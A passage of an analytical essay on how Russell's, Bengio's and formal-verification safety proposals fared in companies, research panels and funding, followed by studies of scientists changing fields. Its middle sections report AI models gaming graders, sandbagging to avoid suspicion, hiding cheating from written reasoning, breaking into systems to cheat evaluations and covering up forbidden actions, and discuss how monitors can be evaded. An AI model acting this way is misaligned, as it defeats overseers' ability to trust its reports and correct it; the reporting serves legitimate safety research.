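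Russell's account of the problem has spread further than his solution. On the review's website, the reviewers sort the agendas by the problems they might help to solve. They list 24, about a third of the total, under the difficulty of specifying human values, which is where Russell began. They list only six under a machine's reasons to resist being switched off or changed, the problem the off-switch game was meant to solve. Others also pointed out, some of them before Russell, that human values are hard to specify, so his influence cannot explain all 24 agendas. Nearly all of the people working on that problem are trying to solve it in a different way from his.

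## What AI companies adopted and how their own methods have fared

Russell's best claim to influence is in the work done inside companies, much of which does not show up in counts of papers. Nearly every commercial chatbot learned what people want from human feedback, which is roughly what he recommended in place of hand-written objectives. Rohin Shah has said that a lot of the early work on RLHF came from Russell's centre, CHAI, and that this reflects well on Russell. If Shah is right, the 500 or more people in post-training, the largest group in the field, work on something that began partly with Russell.

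### Where RLHF came from

Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made the method practical for modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without giving them a reward function. Their co-authors included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. None of the authors listed an affiliation with Russell's centre.

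In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to earn high scores. If the two clips have total scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

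If the network scores the first clip 2 and the second clip 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first. If the person picks the second, training moves the scores closer together. About an hour of such comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function.

Christiano and colleagues mention assistance games, writing that their method could count as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. But the remark comes late in their survey of related work, after they have traced the method to other people. Their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and their way of asking for feedback closely follows another 2012 paper. Seven of the ten earlier papers they list on learning from human ratings or rankings came out by 2015, the year before Russell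 opened his centre.

Russell has a better claim through his older work. The 2017 paper cites his work with Andrew Ng from 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function when people can demonstrate a task. The paper sought a method for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not demonstrate it. It also names Russell among the writers whose worries about misaligned objectives it aimed to address. He therefore helped to define the problem, and his earlier method was one of those the paper set out to improve on.

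Shah did not say which early work he meant. His statement is reasonable if RLHF includes research on learning rewards from people in general, which the centre did a lot of, but it does not fit the 2017 paper. He is more careful about assistance games. Today's chatbots behave much like the assistants in Russell's theory, which Shah calls a clear success of prediction, but he thinks it unlikely that the centre's work on CIRL did much to bring them about. Because Shah is a former student who admires the theory, his doubt is fairly strong evidence that companies would have built much the same products without it.

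### What RLHF leaves out

In both RLHF and assistance games, the machine is not given the goal at the start and uses a person's choices as evidence about it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, a simple example of the assumptions about human error that Armstrong and Mindermann showed every designer has to make.

The two approaches differ in how they use uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues trained several scoring networks on different samples of the comparisons. Where the networks disagree, the system has not yet learned what people want. The researchers used this disagreement only to choose which clips to show people next. They called this selection method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse in some tasks. The system itself learned only from the networks' average score.

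Suppose two equally trusted networks score an action at +10 and −6. The average is +2, so a system trained on the average learns to take the action. A machine in the off-switch game with the same beliefs would expect 2 from acting and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 from asking a reliable human, so it would ask. RLHF trains a system to act as if it had nothing more to learn, the condition under which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting on the average is correct.

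Chatbots ask clarifying questions mainly because training rewarded them for it, not because anyone programmed them to calculate how useful an answer would be. Companies also keep collecting feedback and retraining their models. The company is then uncertain about what people want, but the model doesn't have to be. A company that notices a mistake can correct it in the next version, but this gives the current version no reason to accept being switched off.

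Lawrence Chan, a PhD student at Russell's centre, gave a practical reason for the omission in a reply to Alexander's essay. An assistance game needs explicit probabilities for a vast number of possible goals. Apart from a half-joking suggestion to ask a language model how sure it was, Chan knew of no good way to get these for the kinds of task the best AI systems were doing, and expected nobody to find one before AGI arrived. Companies therefore adopted the part of the idea they knew how to build and left out the part that Russell's argument about shutdown depends on.

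### Russell's students and colleagues

Russell may have influenced companies more through the people he trained. Chan, whom Russell advised, warned outsiders not to treat the centre as one team working on assistance games. By Chan's estimate, fewer than half of its people focused on the dangers of very advanced AI, and perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games, which would be fewer than one in eight overall.

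Chan was not one of them, partly because of Yudkowsky's objections. Chan wanted methods that would still work when designers got the machine "a fair bit wrong". In another student's informal survey at the centre, two-thirds of respondents sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. They knew Russell's case better than almost anyone, so their disagreement is some evidence that an eminent professor's students do not simply adopt the professor's programme. It also suggests that Russell gave them a good deal of freedom.

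The centre's output was correspondingly varied. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, counts 32 papers by student researchers in a year. In one, the researchers beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that no human player would have fallen for. Attacks like this on trained networks belong to the empirical agendas. Adam Gleave, one of the lead researchers, finished a PhD that year and left for FAR.AI. Of the other three new graduates, one went to DeepMind and two took university posts.

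Shah and Anca Dragan now lead safety work at Google DeepMind. Dragan was still publishing on assistance games in 2025, but the job at Google is to make a commercial language model safe. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out the company's approach for its latest model. The methods in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) include safety training, filters, monitoring, and tests by the company and outsiders. Shah has recently researched how to read models' written reasoning and test whether they scheme.

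Two people from Russell's circle therefore have a large say in how one of the biggest AI companies handles safety, but they use methods other than his. They may have brought some of Russell's thinking about what an assistant should do, but nobody can measure that from published documents. Both might have ended up in safety research without him. Still, the centre gave people a place to do this work at a leading university when there were few others, which is probably Russell's most important effect on the companies.

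### Why companies have not adopted Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal is too recent for a generation of students to have learned it, so it has to reach companies more directly. In April 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that one reason for the companies' lack of interest was that they did not really understand the idea, since he had not yet published the mathematics.

Bengio put more weight on competition. From conversations with people at the leading companies, he had concluded that they were putting all their attention into small improvements to the current recipe. They had the money to try a different one but not the attention, because a new recipe also takes people and new code, and rivals would keep advancing in the meantime. Wiblin suggested that a company already losing the race might have less to lose from trying a new recipe. Bengio found this plausible but did not name such a company.

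He has planned for this. He expects companies to accept a guardrail more readily than a model trained from scratch, because they can add it to a system they already have. He thinks the first customers will probably be in fields such as banking or the military, where an unreliable agent can do serious damage. To convince them, LawZero plans to compare small models trained with its method to ordinary models of the same size, and to check whether a larger model becomes more honest as fine-tuning continues.

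LawZero may find it hard to show that its method does not make a model less capable. Bengio said that in its early experiments, most open-weight models did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the tests. If he is right, a sceptical company could blame LawZero's method for a drop in a model's score when the original score was inflated.

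No leading AI company has publicly adopted Scientist AI or published a detailed reply to it since the mathematics became public in July 2026. Nvidia's donation of computing resources is the closest thing to industry support, but it does not commit Nvidia to using the result. Five months is too short for a company to train a new kind of model, but long enough for its researchers to respond to a theorem in writing. The unpublished mathematics was therefore probably never the main obstacle, and Bengio's explanation about attention seems more plausible than his explanation about understanding. Companies will have more to respond to if LawZero demonstrates a working guardrail in 2027, as it plans to.

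Formal guarantees have made no more progress in companies, at least for the models themselves. Google organises its safety report around threat models, tests, safeguards and monitoring, with no section on formal proof. Anthropic's *Alignment*, an overview of the company's research team, divides the work into training on the one hand and evaluation and oversight on the other. Companies may verify some of the ordinary software around a model, but none of the leading ones appears to rely on a proof that a model is safe.

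A lack of contact or tools does not explain this. Several senior industry researchers were among the 51 people who attended a workshop on provably safe and beneficial AI held by Russell's centre in October 2022. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own theorem-proving systems, but they have no exact statement of what it means for a chatbot to be safe that those systems could try to prove.

### Models that learn to please the grader

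Companies still use methods that Bengio calls a game of cat and mouse, so those methods deserve the same scrutiny as his. Some of the best evidence for his criticism comes from a study that OpenAI took part in. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers want or to do whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

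An honest model and one that only optimizes for high marks are normally impossible to tell apart. If a grader catches every lie, both will tell the truth and get the same score. Højmark and colleagues distinguished between them by fine-tuning two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

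They did this with versions of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

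The later version had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before the fine-tuning, so the first set of documents hardly changed its behaviour. It became honest when the documents said that honesty would earn a reward. On a set of 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, behaviour changed much less over the run. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become more responsive to documents in general.

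Like the machine in an assistance game, these models act as though someone's wishes matter and they are uncertain what those wishes are, so they adjust when they get new evidence. But the wishes they attend to are the grader's. Russell's framework assumes that the machine shares the human's reward, whereas reinforcement learning in this training run seems to have produced models that share something closer to the grader's.

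Other researchers had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this version shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

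None of these o3 versions was the one OpenAI released, and safety training may reduce the problem. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training will be enough, because a model punished for a bad answer may learn only that this grader punishes that answer. They expect the tendency to grow as companies use more reinforcement learning.

They first tested models by stating the grader's preference in the prompt and seeing whether the model followed it. Some models recognised this as a test, and one chose what users wanted because it reasoned that the graders would reward that. The researchers switched to fine-tuning largely to avoid this problem. Their method works for now and gives developers a new number to watch during training. Nobody knows whether it will work on a model that can tell which of its beliefs came from invented documents.

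### When written reasoning stops giving warnings

Many of the successes of monitoring depend on models writing out their reasoning before they act, but training can easily make that reasoning less useful for monitoring. Dragan and Popa described a small training run at Google, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

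*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from Google's longer report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

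Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew in line with the signs of cheating, to 126. A monitor reading the reasoning would have missed about 11 of them at the start and 46 at the end. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was more than half solved.

The case illustrates Bengio's argument well, because the correction made the behaviour harder to see without making it less common. But Google found the mistake by comparing what the model wrote with what it did, and the simple remedy is not to deliberately penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google follows this practice and published the figures so that others can see why. It also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

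Written reasoning was never a complete record of how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025), researchers asked models separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for some models in use but only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. At that point, better models seemed to be more faithful.

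The trend in 2026 is less reassuring. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These measurements differ from Conmy's, so they do not prove that the newer models give false explanations more often. They do suggest that monitors will have less to read, even without any mistake in training. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not exist yet.

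### Looking inside the model

If models write down less of what they are doing, researchers can try to infer it from the models' internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey said in December 2026 that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that monitors can now learn less from models' written reasoning. Another was a run of incidents that needed investigating, including attacks by Claude and other AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

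Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. This is bad news for Tegmark and Omohundro, whose plan depends on someone extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code. Two of the teams best placed to do that have decided other work is more useful. Neither has shown that this kind of extraction is impossible, and AI may eventually do it.

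The more modest aim has produced usable tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The reconstruction fails if the description does not carry real information. Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

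That is close to what Bengio wants from Scientist AI, an honest account of what a model represents as true, and Anthropic got some of it from an existing model. But the method has a familiar weakness, because training rewards a description for being useful to the second copy, not for being accurate to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

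One empirical method sometimes shows that another has failed. Developers use "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined individual neurons and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A company that relied on a low test score would have been wrong about what its model knew. The same approach helped an auditor find behaviour that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

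AI companies have often improved their methods only after something went wrong outside the laboratory. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they could get away with cheating on an evaluation. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, recounts the incident. Goodfire found a clear signal inside models that accompanies this kind of cheating and built probes that can detect it while the model is working, which might help with future incidents. In October, Anthropic published its own report on unintended actions by Claude. The company called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

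So Bengio is right that the companies are playing cat and mouse, but that does not settle whether their methods will fail. Researchers have repeatedly found failures that the models did not report, in several cases before release, and nobody has yet run Scientist AI on a comparable problem. But each success applies only to the models tested and gives little assurance about considerably more capable ones. Bengio considers even a 1% chance of disaster unacceptable, and these methods cannot show that the risk is anywhere near that low.

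Monitors that read an agent's internal activity may still compete with Bengio's guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies have two kinds of monitor, a small classifier that a clever agent can outwit and a large language model that may itself be dishonest. A monitor that reads internal activity is a third kind, and it may not need to be as intelligent as the agent because it uses what the agent has already worked out. Anthropic already runs such monitors, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. If developers trained a model to avoid setting them off, it might learn to cheat without producing the signal they detect, much as Google's model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

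## Research priorities set by governments and expert panels

Companies mostly pay for research that helps with their next model. Governments can pay for work with no immediate commercial use, and expert panels advise them on what to fund, so an idea that companies passed over might still reach researchers this way. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark have put a lot of effort into this route. All three helped write an international list of research priorities, and Bengio chairs the report on AI risks that governments asked for at their 2023 summit.

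### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They came from universities, governments and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result and includes all three proposals.

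Assistance games appear in one sentence, as a way to learn goals that a user has not fully specified, at the end of a paragraph about systems that follow their instructions literally but miss the intention. Song and colleagues discuss off-switches and corrigibility in a different chapter, without mentioning assistance games. Like the companies, they took up Russell's idea about learning what people want but left out the argument about shutdown.

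Bengio's ideas appear in two places in the document. One line lists "minimally-agentic systems" among the ways to avoid dangerous capabilities. A later passage suggests that Scientist AI could estimate the probability that an agent's action would violate any plausible reading of a safety specification, and reject risky actions. It adds that some approaches could guarantee that unsafe actions will be identified, with numerical limits on the error. This claim is stronger than anything Bengio has proved since, because the limit in his 2026 theorem depends on two numbers that nobody can calculate.

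Formal guarantees get the most space and their own subsection, which covers turning what a network has learned into verified code, building world models with formal guarantees, and assembling large systems from small verified parts. Song and colleagues concede that the first method would capture only some of what a network has learned. They also warn that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

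### What changed in a year

A second meeting in May 2026 led to a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). By then people were using AI agents widely, and criminals were using AI to carry out cyberattacks and make sexual abuse images. The new edition puts three problems first: misuse, the safety of models that anyone can download, and models that recognise tests or undermine oversight. Research on these problems can go ahead without any of the three proposals.

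The sentence on assistance games remains, and a new one after it describes unsolved problems in defining a user's true goals when preferences are incomplete or can change. This is a fair criticism of the original model, in which the human's preferences stay fixed.

Formal guarantees no longer have their own subsection. One paragraph now covers all three methods, under a note that they are "not currently common or practical for frontier AI systems". A passage on sandboxing, or restricting what an agent can do, for example by cutting off its internet access, has replaced the line on minimally agentic systems. Sandboxing does not change the agent's goals, whereas Bengio first wanted to build a system that had no goals.

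Scientist AI did best of the three. It is still described as a possible guardrail, and a new summary for policymakers lists non-agentic guardrails as one of several priorities for preventing loss of control. The sentence about guaranteeing that unsafe actions will be identified remains without a caveat, although the suggestion before it now begins with "it is possible that".

### The International AI Safety Report

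The *International AI Safety Report* summarises the evidence on AI risks for governments and does not recommend policies. In the latest edition, which has more than 200 pages, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) spend two sentences on non-agentic AI. They describe research that tries to separate the ability to predict from agency, and suggest that the resulting systems could add a layer of oversight for untrusted agents. They do not use the name Scientist AI, but the only paper they cite there is Bengio's.

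Bengio, Clare and colleagues give mathematical proof one paragraph, most of which describes its limitations. Proofs assume that a model will be used in the same conditions in which it was tested, nobody has tried them against many kinds of attacker, and they do not yet work for large models. Bengio and colleagues also report "significant debate among experts" over whether formal verification and interpretability are promising.

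They clearly explain Russell's starting point, that the goal a developer gives a system may be a poor stand-in for the intended one. But their section on technical safeguards discusses human feedback and what to do when people disagree without mentioning assistance games.

| | Singapore Consensus 2025 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | One sentence | One sentence, followed by a caveat | Absent from the section on safeguards |
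| Non-agentic AI | One line, and a passage on Scientist AI as a guardrail | A passage on Scientist AI as a guardrail, and a mention in the policy summary | Two sentences, without the name |
| Formal guarantees | A subsection and a passage on verification, with a caveat | One paragraph, with stronger caveats | One paragraph, mostly caveats |

### Who wrote the documents

Bengio, Russell and Tegmark were three of the eight members of the committee that drafted the 2025 Consensus, and Tegmark was also one of its five writing coordinators. In 2026 all three sat on the 14-member steering committee. Bengio has final responsibility for the *International AI Safety Report*, and Russell is one of its senior advisers. Omohundro is not a named contributor to any of the three documents.

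The inclusion of their ideas is weak evidence that anyone else was persuaded, because it would have been odd to leave them out. The people who met in Singapore commented on the drafts and could have objected. But a researcher who thinks an idea unpromising has little reason to argue over one sentence in a long list, especially when the person who proposed the idea is on the committee. Researchers can also agree much more easily that an idea deserves some research than that it is likely to work.

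The Consensus and the *International AI Safety Report* do not amount to two separate endorsements. Several people worked on both, including Bengio, Russell, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann. Song and colleagues say that the Consensus builds on the first edition of the report, and the second edition cites the Consensus as an example of an expert-led initiative.

The cuts are more informative than the inclusions, because the same three men were on the committee when they were made. Tegmark could presumably have argued for keeping the subsection on guaranteed safety, so either he didn't or his argument failed. But the cut is not clear evidence that his proposal was rejected on its merits. Tegmark was no longer a writing coordinator in 2026, and the new edition added sections on agents and downloadable models and dropped other material, including the passage on corrigibility.

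The two sentences on non-agentic AI also count in Bengio's favour in one respect. As chair, he shared full discretion over the report's content with its independent writers, and he could probably have got more space for his own plan if he had wanted to advertise it.

Even a prominent place in such a document might not change what anybody works on. The 2026 Consensus lists such a broad range of priorities that a funder could cite it in support of almost any safety project, and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank them. Estimates of who works on what are much better evidence of influence on research, and the three proposals have a small share in those estimates. Those shares usually change only when somebody pays people to do the work.

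### ARIA's gatekeeper

The British research agency ARIA funded work on guaranteed safety through its Safeguarded AI programme, which had a budget of £59 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The programme aimed to build what ARIA calls a gatekeeper, an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to give AI the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

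The programme had three parts. One group of researchers would create a language for writing world models and specifications, and software for checking proofs. Another would use advanced AI to help experts build the models and to train systems that could be verified. A third would test the gatekeeper on real problems, such as running energy networks or clinical trials.

David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, designed and directed the programme. All four late-career entrants were his co-authors on that paper. Of the four, Bengio had the largest part in the programme, which he joined in 2024 as scientific director. ARIA has also funded his work on Scientist AI. But Dalrymple already had a similar plan in 2023. The largest public investment in this kind of research therefore owes at least as much to Dalrymple, a much less famous researcher who controlled a budget,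 as to the four entrants. Their eminence may have made it easier for ARIA to defend spending so much on an untested idea.

ARIA planned for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning part. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page on its funding calls, lists the award at £18 million, nearly a third of the budget. ARIA first paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. The winner would have worked from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*.

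ARIA stopped the selection in late 2025 without choosing a winner. In a November interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the capabilities he had wanted to fund to arrive soon by default. A colleague had asked what would happen if they just stopped, and once he realised this was a real option, he quickly agreed.

The change was large for such a small field. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year and half of the £18 million had gone on computing, the rest would have employed 30 people for two years, in a field of perhaps 10 to 100 people. ARIA kept the money in the programme but moved it to the tools for writing models and checking proofs, as its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* explains.

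The new thesis gives a second reason for changing course, which is that ARIA had come to think countries were less likely to agree in time on how to use a gatekeeper. ARIA therefore decided to concentrate on making society more resilient. This reason is more worrying for Tegmark and Omohundro than Dalrymple's, because their plan needs nearly everyone to use hardware that checks proofs. Dalrymple's reason is closer to good news for them, since they had always expected AI to become good at finding proofs without special help.

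ARIA's programme has moved towards the kind of claim that critics dispute least, although ARIA did not say that they were right about world models. According to its main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the work on applications now focuses primarily on cybersecurity, where a proof can often be about code that people can inspect. A proof about a clinical trial would need a model of the patients as well. Goldhaber and Omohundro had also recommended securing infrastructure first.

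The programme has produced software tools, which ARIA plans to develop into open infrastructure. ARIA never chose a team to do the machine learning for the gatekeeper. It has also announced a new phase for the programme after Dalrymple's leadership. If people outside the programme start using the tools, that will be stronger evidence of influence than the original budget was, because a grant shows only that researchers will work on an idea while they are paid to.

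### A fund for many theories

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, instead invites researchers to propose their own ideas through its Alignment Project. The fund started with £15 million in the summer of 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the UK government announced the first 60 grants in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Other backers include ARIA, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

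The UK AI Security Institute requires projects to address one of two broad questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they may try to, or how to design systems that do not try. Bengio's guardrail would suit the first question and Russell's assistance games the second, but so would many other ideas, such as AI control for the first.

Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applications came from 42 countries, so about one in thirteen succeeded. The winning projects draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Public funders are therefore willing to pay for theory, and many researchers want to do it, so a general lack of interest cannot explain why so few people have taken up the three proposals.

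One of the 60 grants went to LawZero for Scientist AI. Because the fund had so many applicants, the grant is better evidence that somebody was persuaded than a sentence in a document Bengio helped to write, though he is also one of the fund's expert advisers. It does not count as uptake, because it pays Bengio's own organisation to continue working on his idea. An award to a team unconnected with LawZero to test the predictor or attack its guardrail would count. The institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026, and Bengio and his colleagues published the mathematics such a team would need that same summer.

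## How eminent newcomers fare in other sciences

The three proposals may have few followers because other researchers found them weak, or because this is what usually happens when famous scientists change subject. Studies of careers in other sciences, which offer a rough comparison, find that a famous name attracts readers and lenient reviewers, but that work far from a scientist's own subject tends to have less impact.

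### Moving away from one's own subject

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. It gave each paper a "pivot" score from 0 to 1, based on how much the journals it cited differed from those its author had cited over the previous three years. Suppose a physicist has recently taken 80% of their references from one physics journal and 20% from one computing journal. A new paper with the same mix scores 0, one with the proportions reversed scores about 0.53, and one that cites neither journal scores 1.

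Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the most cited 5% for its field and year. The further authors had moved from their recent work, the less likely they were to produce a hit, a pattern the researchers call the pivot penalty. They found it again when they replaced the 40,225 journals with 154 broad fields, compared each paper with everything its author had published before, and looked at 1.8 million American patents.

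*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds a similar penalty in admissions to PhD programmes, where applicants who change discipline have hardly any reputation to lose. Part of the penalty must therefore come from something other than lost reputation, such as a lack of training in the new field, which fame earned elsewhere does not supply. The same study has suggestive evidence that a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field removes about three quarters of the penalty, so newcomers may gain a good deal from an ally who already works there.

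Experience seems to help newcomers somewhat. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* finds that biomedical researchers who are one standard deviation more specialised write papers with about 26% more impact. This reward shrinks over a career but never reverses, so senior scientists lose less by branching out than junior ones do, though on average they still don't gain. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists change topic less than others in the first 12 years of their careers and more afterwards. This doesn't prove that switching made them productive, because a professor with a large group can work on several topics at once.

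### After the highest prizes

Winners of major prizes are a closer comparison with Bengio or Russell, because they are already famous and many change subject. Li, Yin and colleagues traced the careers of 545 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine in *Scientific elite revisited* (2020). The chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, for example, worked almost exclusively on cage-like molecules called cryptands until he shared the 1987 prize for them. He then spent most of the next ten years on self-assembly, a topic he had never published on.

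Like Lehn, other laureates often changed topics after their prize. Li and colleagues picked one paper from the four years before each prize and one from the four years after. The two were on the same topic 36.8% of the time, versus 45.2% for papers picked the same way around a randomly chosen year in the same careers.

The average impact of the Nobel laureates' papers fell by 11.1% in the year after the prize, and by 18.1% for physicists, but recovered by the fourth year. Li and colleagues take the dip as a sign that scientists pay attention to the quality of work and not to the status of its author. They do not claim that the change of topic caused the dip. The dip is modest, because a paper with 11% less impact than a laureate's usual work is probably still well above average.

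*Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients* (Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis, 2023) compared the three years before an award with the three years after it. Nobel laureates' later work received a median of 80.5 fewer citations. For MacArthur Fellows, who are often younger, the difference was 2 and could easily have been chance. The Nobel result is not fully independent of other evidence for a dip, since many of the laureates must be the same people.

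The best estimate of how much changing subject reduces a researcher's output comes from mathematics. The economists Borjas and Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal with mathematicians who had won only other prestigious prizes. The two groups had published at similar rates beforehand. According to a summary by the Pew Research Center, the medallists' annual output then fell by 24%, and other mathematicians cited their papers less often. About half of the fall in output, or roughly one paper in eight, came from spending more time on unfamiliar areas.

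### One paper under two names

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) directly tested how a famous name affects the reception of a piece of work, using a finance paper that two of them had written together. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42.

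A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, in invitations that named Smith, Inoua or no author. Of the people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

To find out whether the name also affected reviewers' judgement, Huber and colleagues looked at people who had accepted an anonymous invitation and only then received a manuscript with one name on it or none:

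| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

These are very large differences for an identical text. Reviewers who saw Smith's name even thought the data supported the conclusions better.

The experiment used a single paper at a single journal. According to *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review*, controlled experiments of this kind are rare, often cover only one journal or conference, and can contradict each other. Smith was also not a newcomer, because he had won his prize for experimental economics and the journal publishes behavioural and experimental finance. Nobody has run the same test with an eminent newcomer, such as a famous cosmologist writing on computer security. A reviewer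 also gives up very little by recommending a paper, whereas a researcher who builds on a new theory may spend years on it.

### What an honour does for older papers

Famous scientists may get more citations simply because they do better work. To separate the effect of fame from that of quality, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied papers that scientists had written before being appointed investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major honour. The appointment could change people's opinion of an older paper but not its quality. They matched 3,636 of these papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes. Each pair had appeared in the same journal and year and had collected citations at almost the same rate until the appointment.

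The appointment made little difference overall. Papers at least two years old at the time showed no clear gain in the simple comparison. Papers from the year before the appointment received about 24 more citations over the next ten years than the comparison papers, which averaged 68. That would move a typical paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st. MIT News, reporting on the version published in 2014, gave the overall increase as 12%, but in the working paper that figure is the gap for papers written after the appointment. Those papers may actually have been better, because investigators also receive large research budgets.

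The honour increased citations most when readers had little else to judge a paper by. The gain was about twice as large for papers in less prestigious journals, and it was concentrated in work that was novel or drew on unrelated fields. Less eminent winners gained more than those who were already very well known. The extra citations came slightly more from closely related research than from elsewhere, so Azoulay, Stuart and Wang tentatively conclude that these citations were more than polite mentions.

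### Fields that lose a star

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) comes closer than citations and reviews do to measuring who does new research on what. It compares the small subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists lived.

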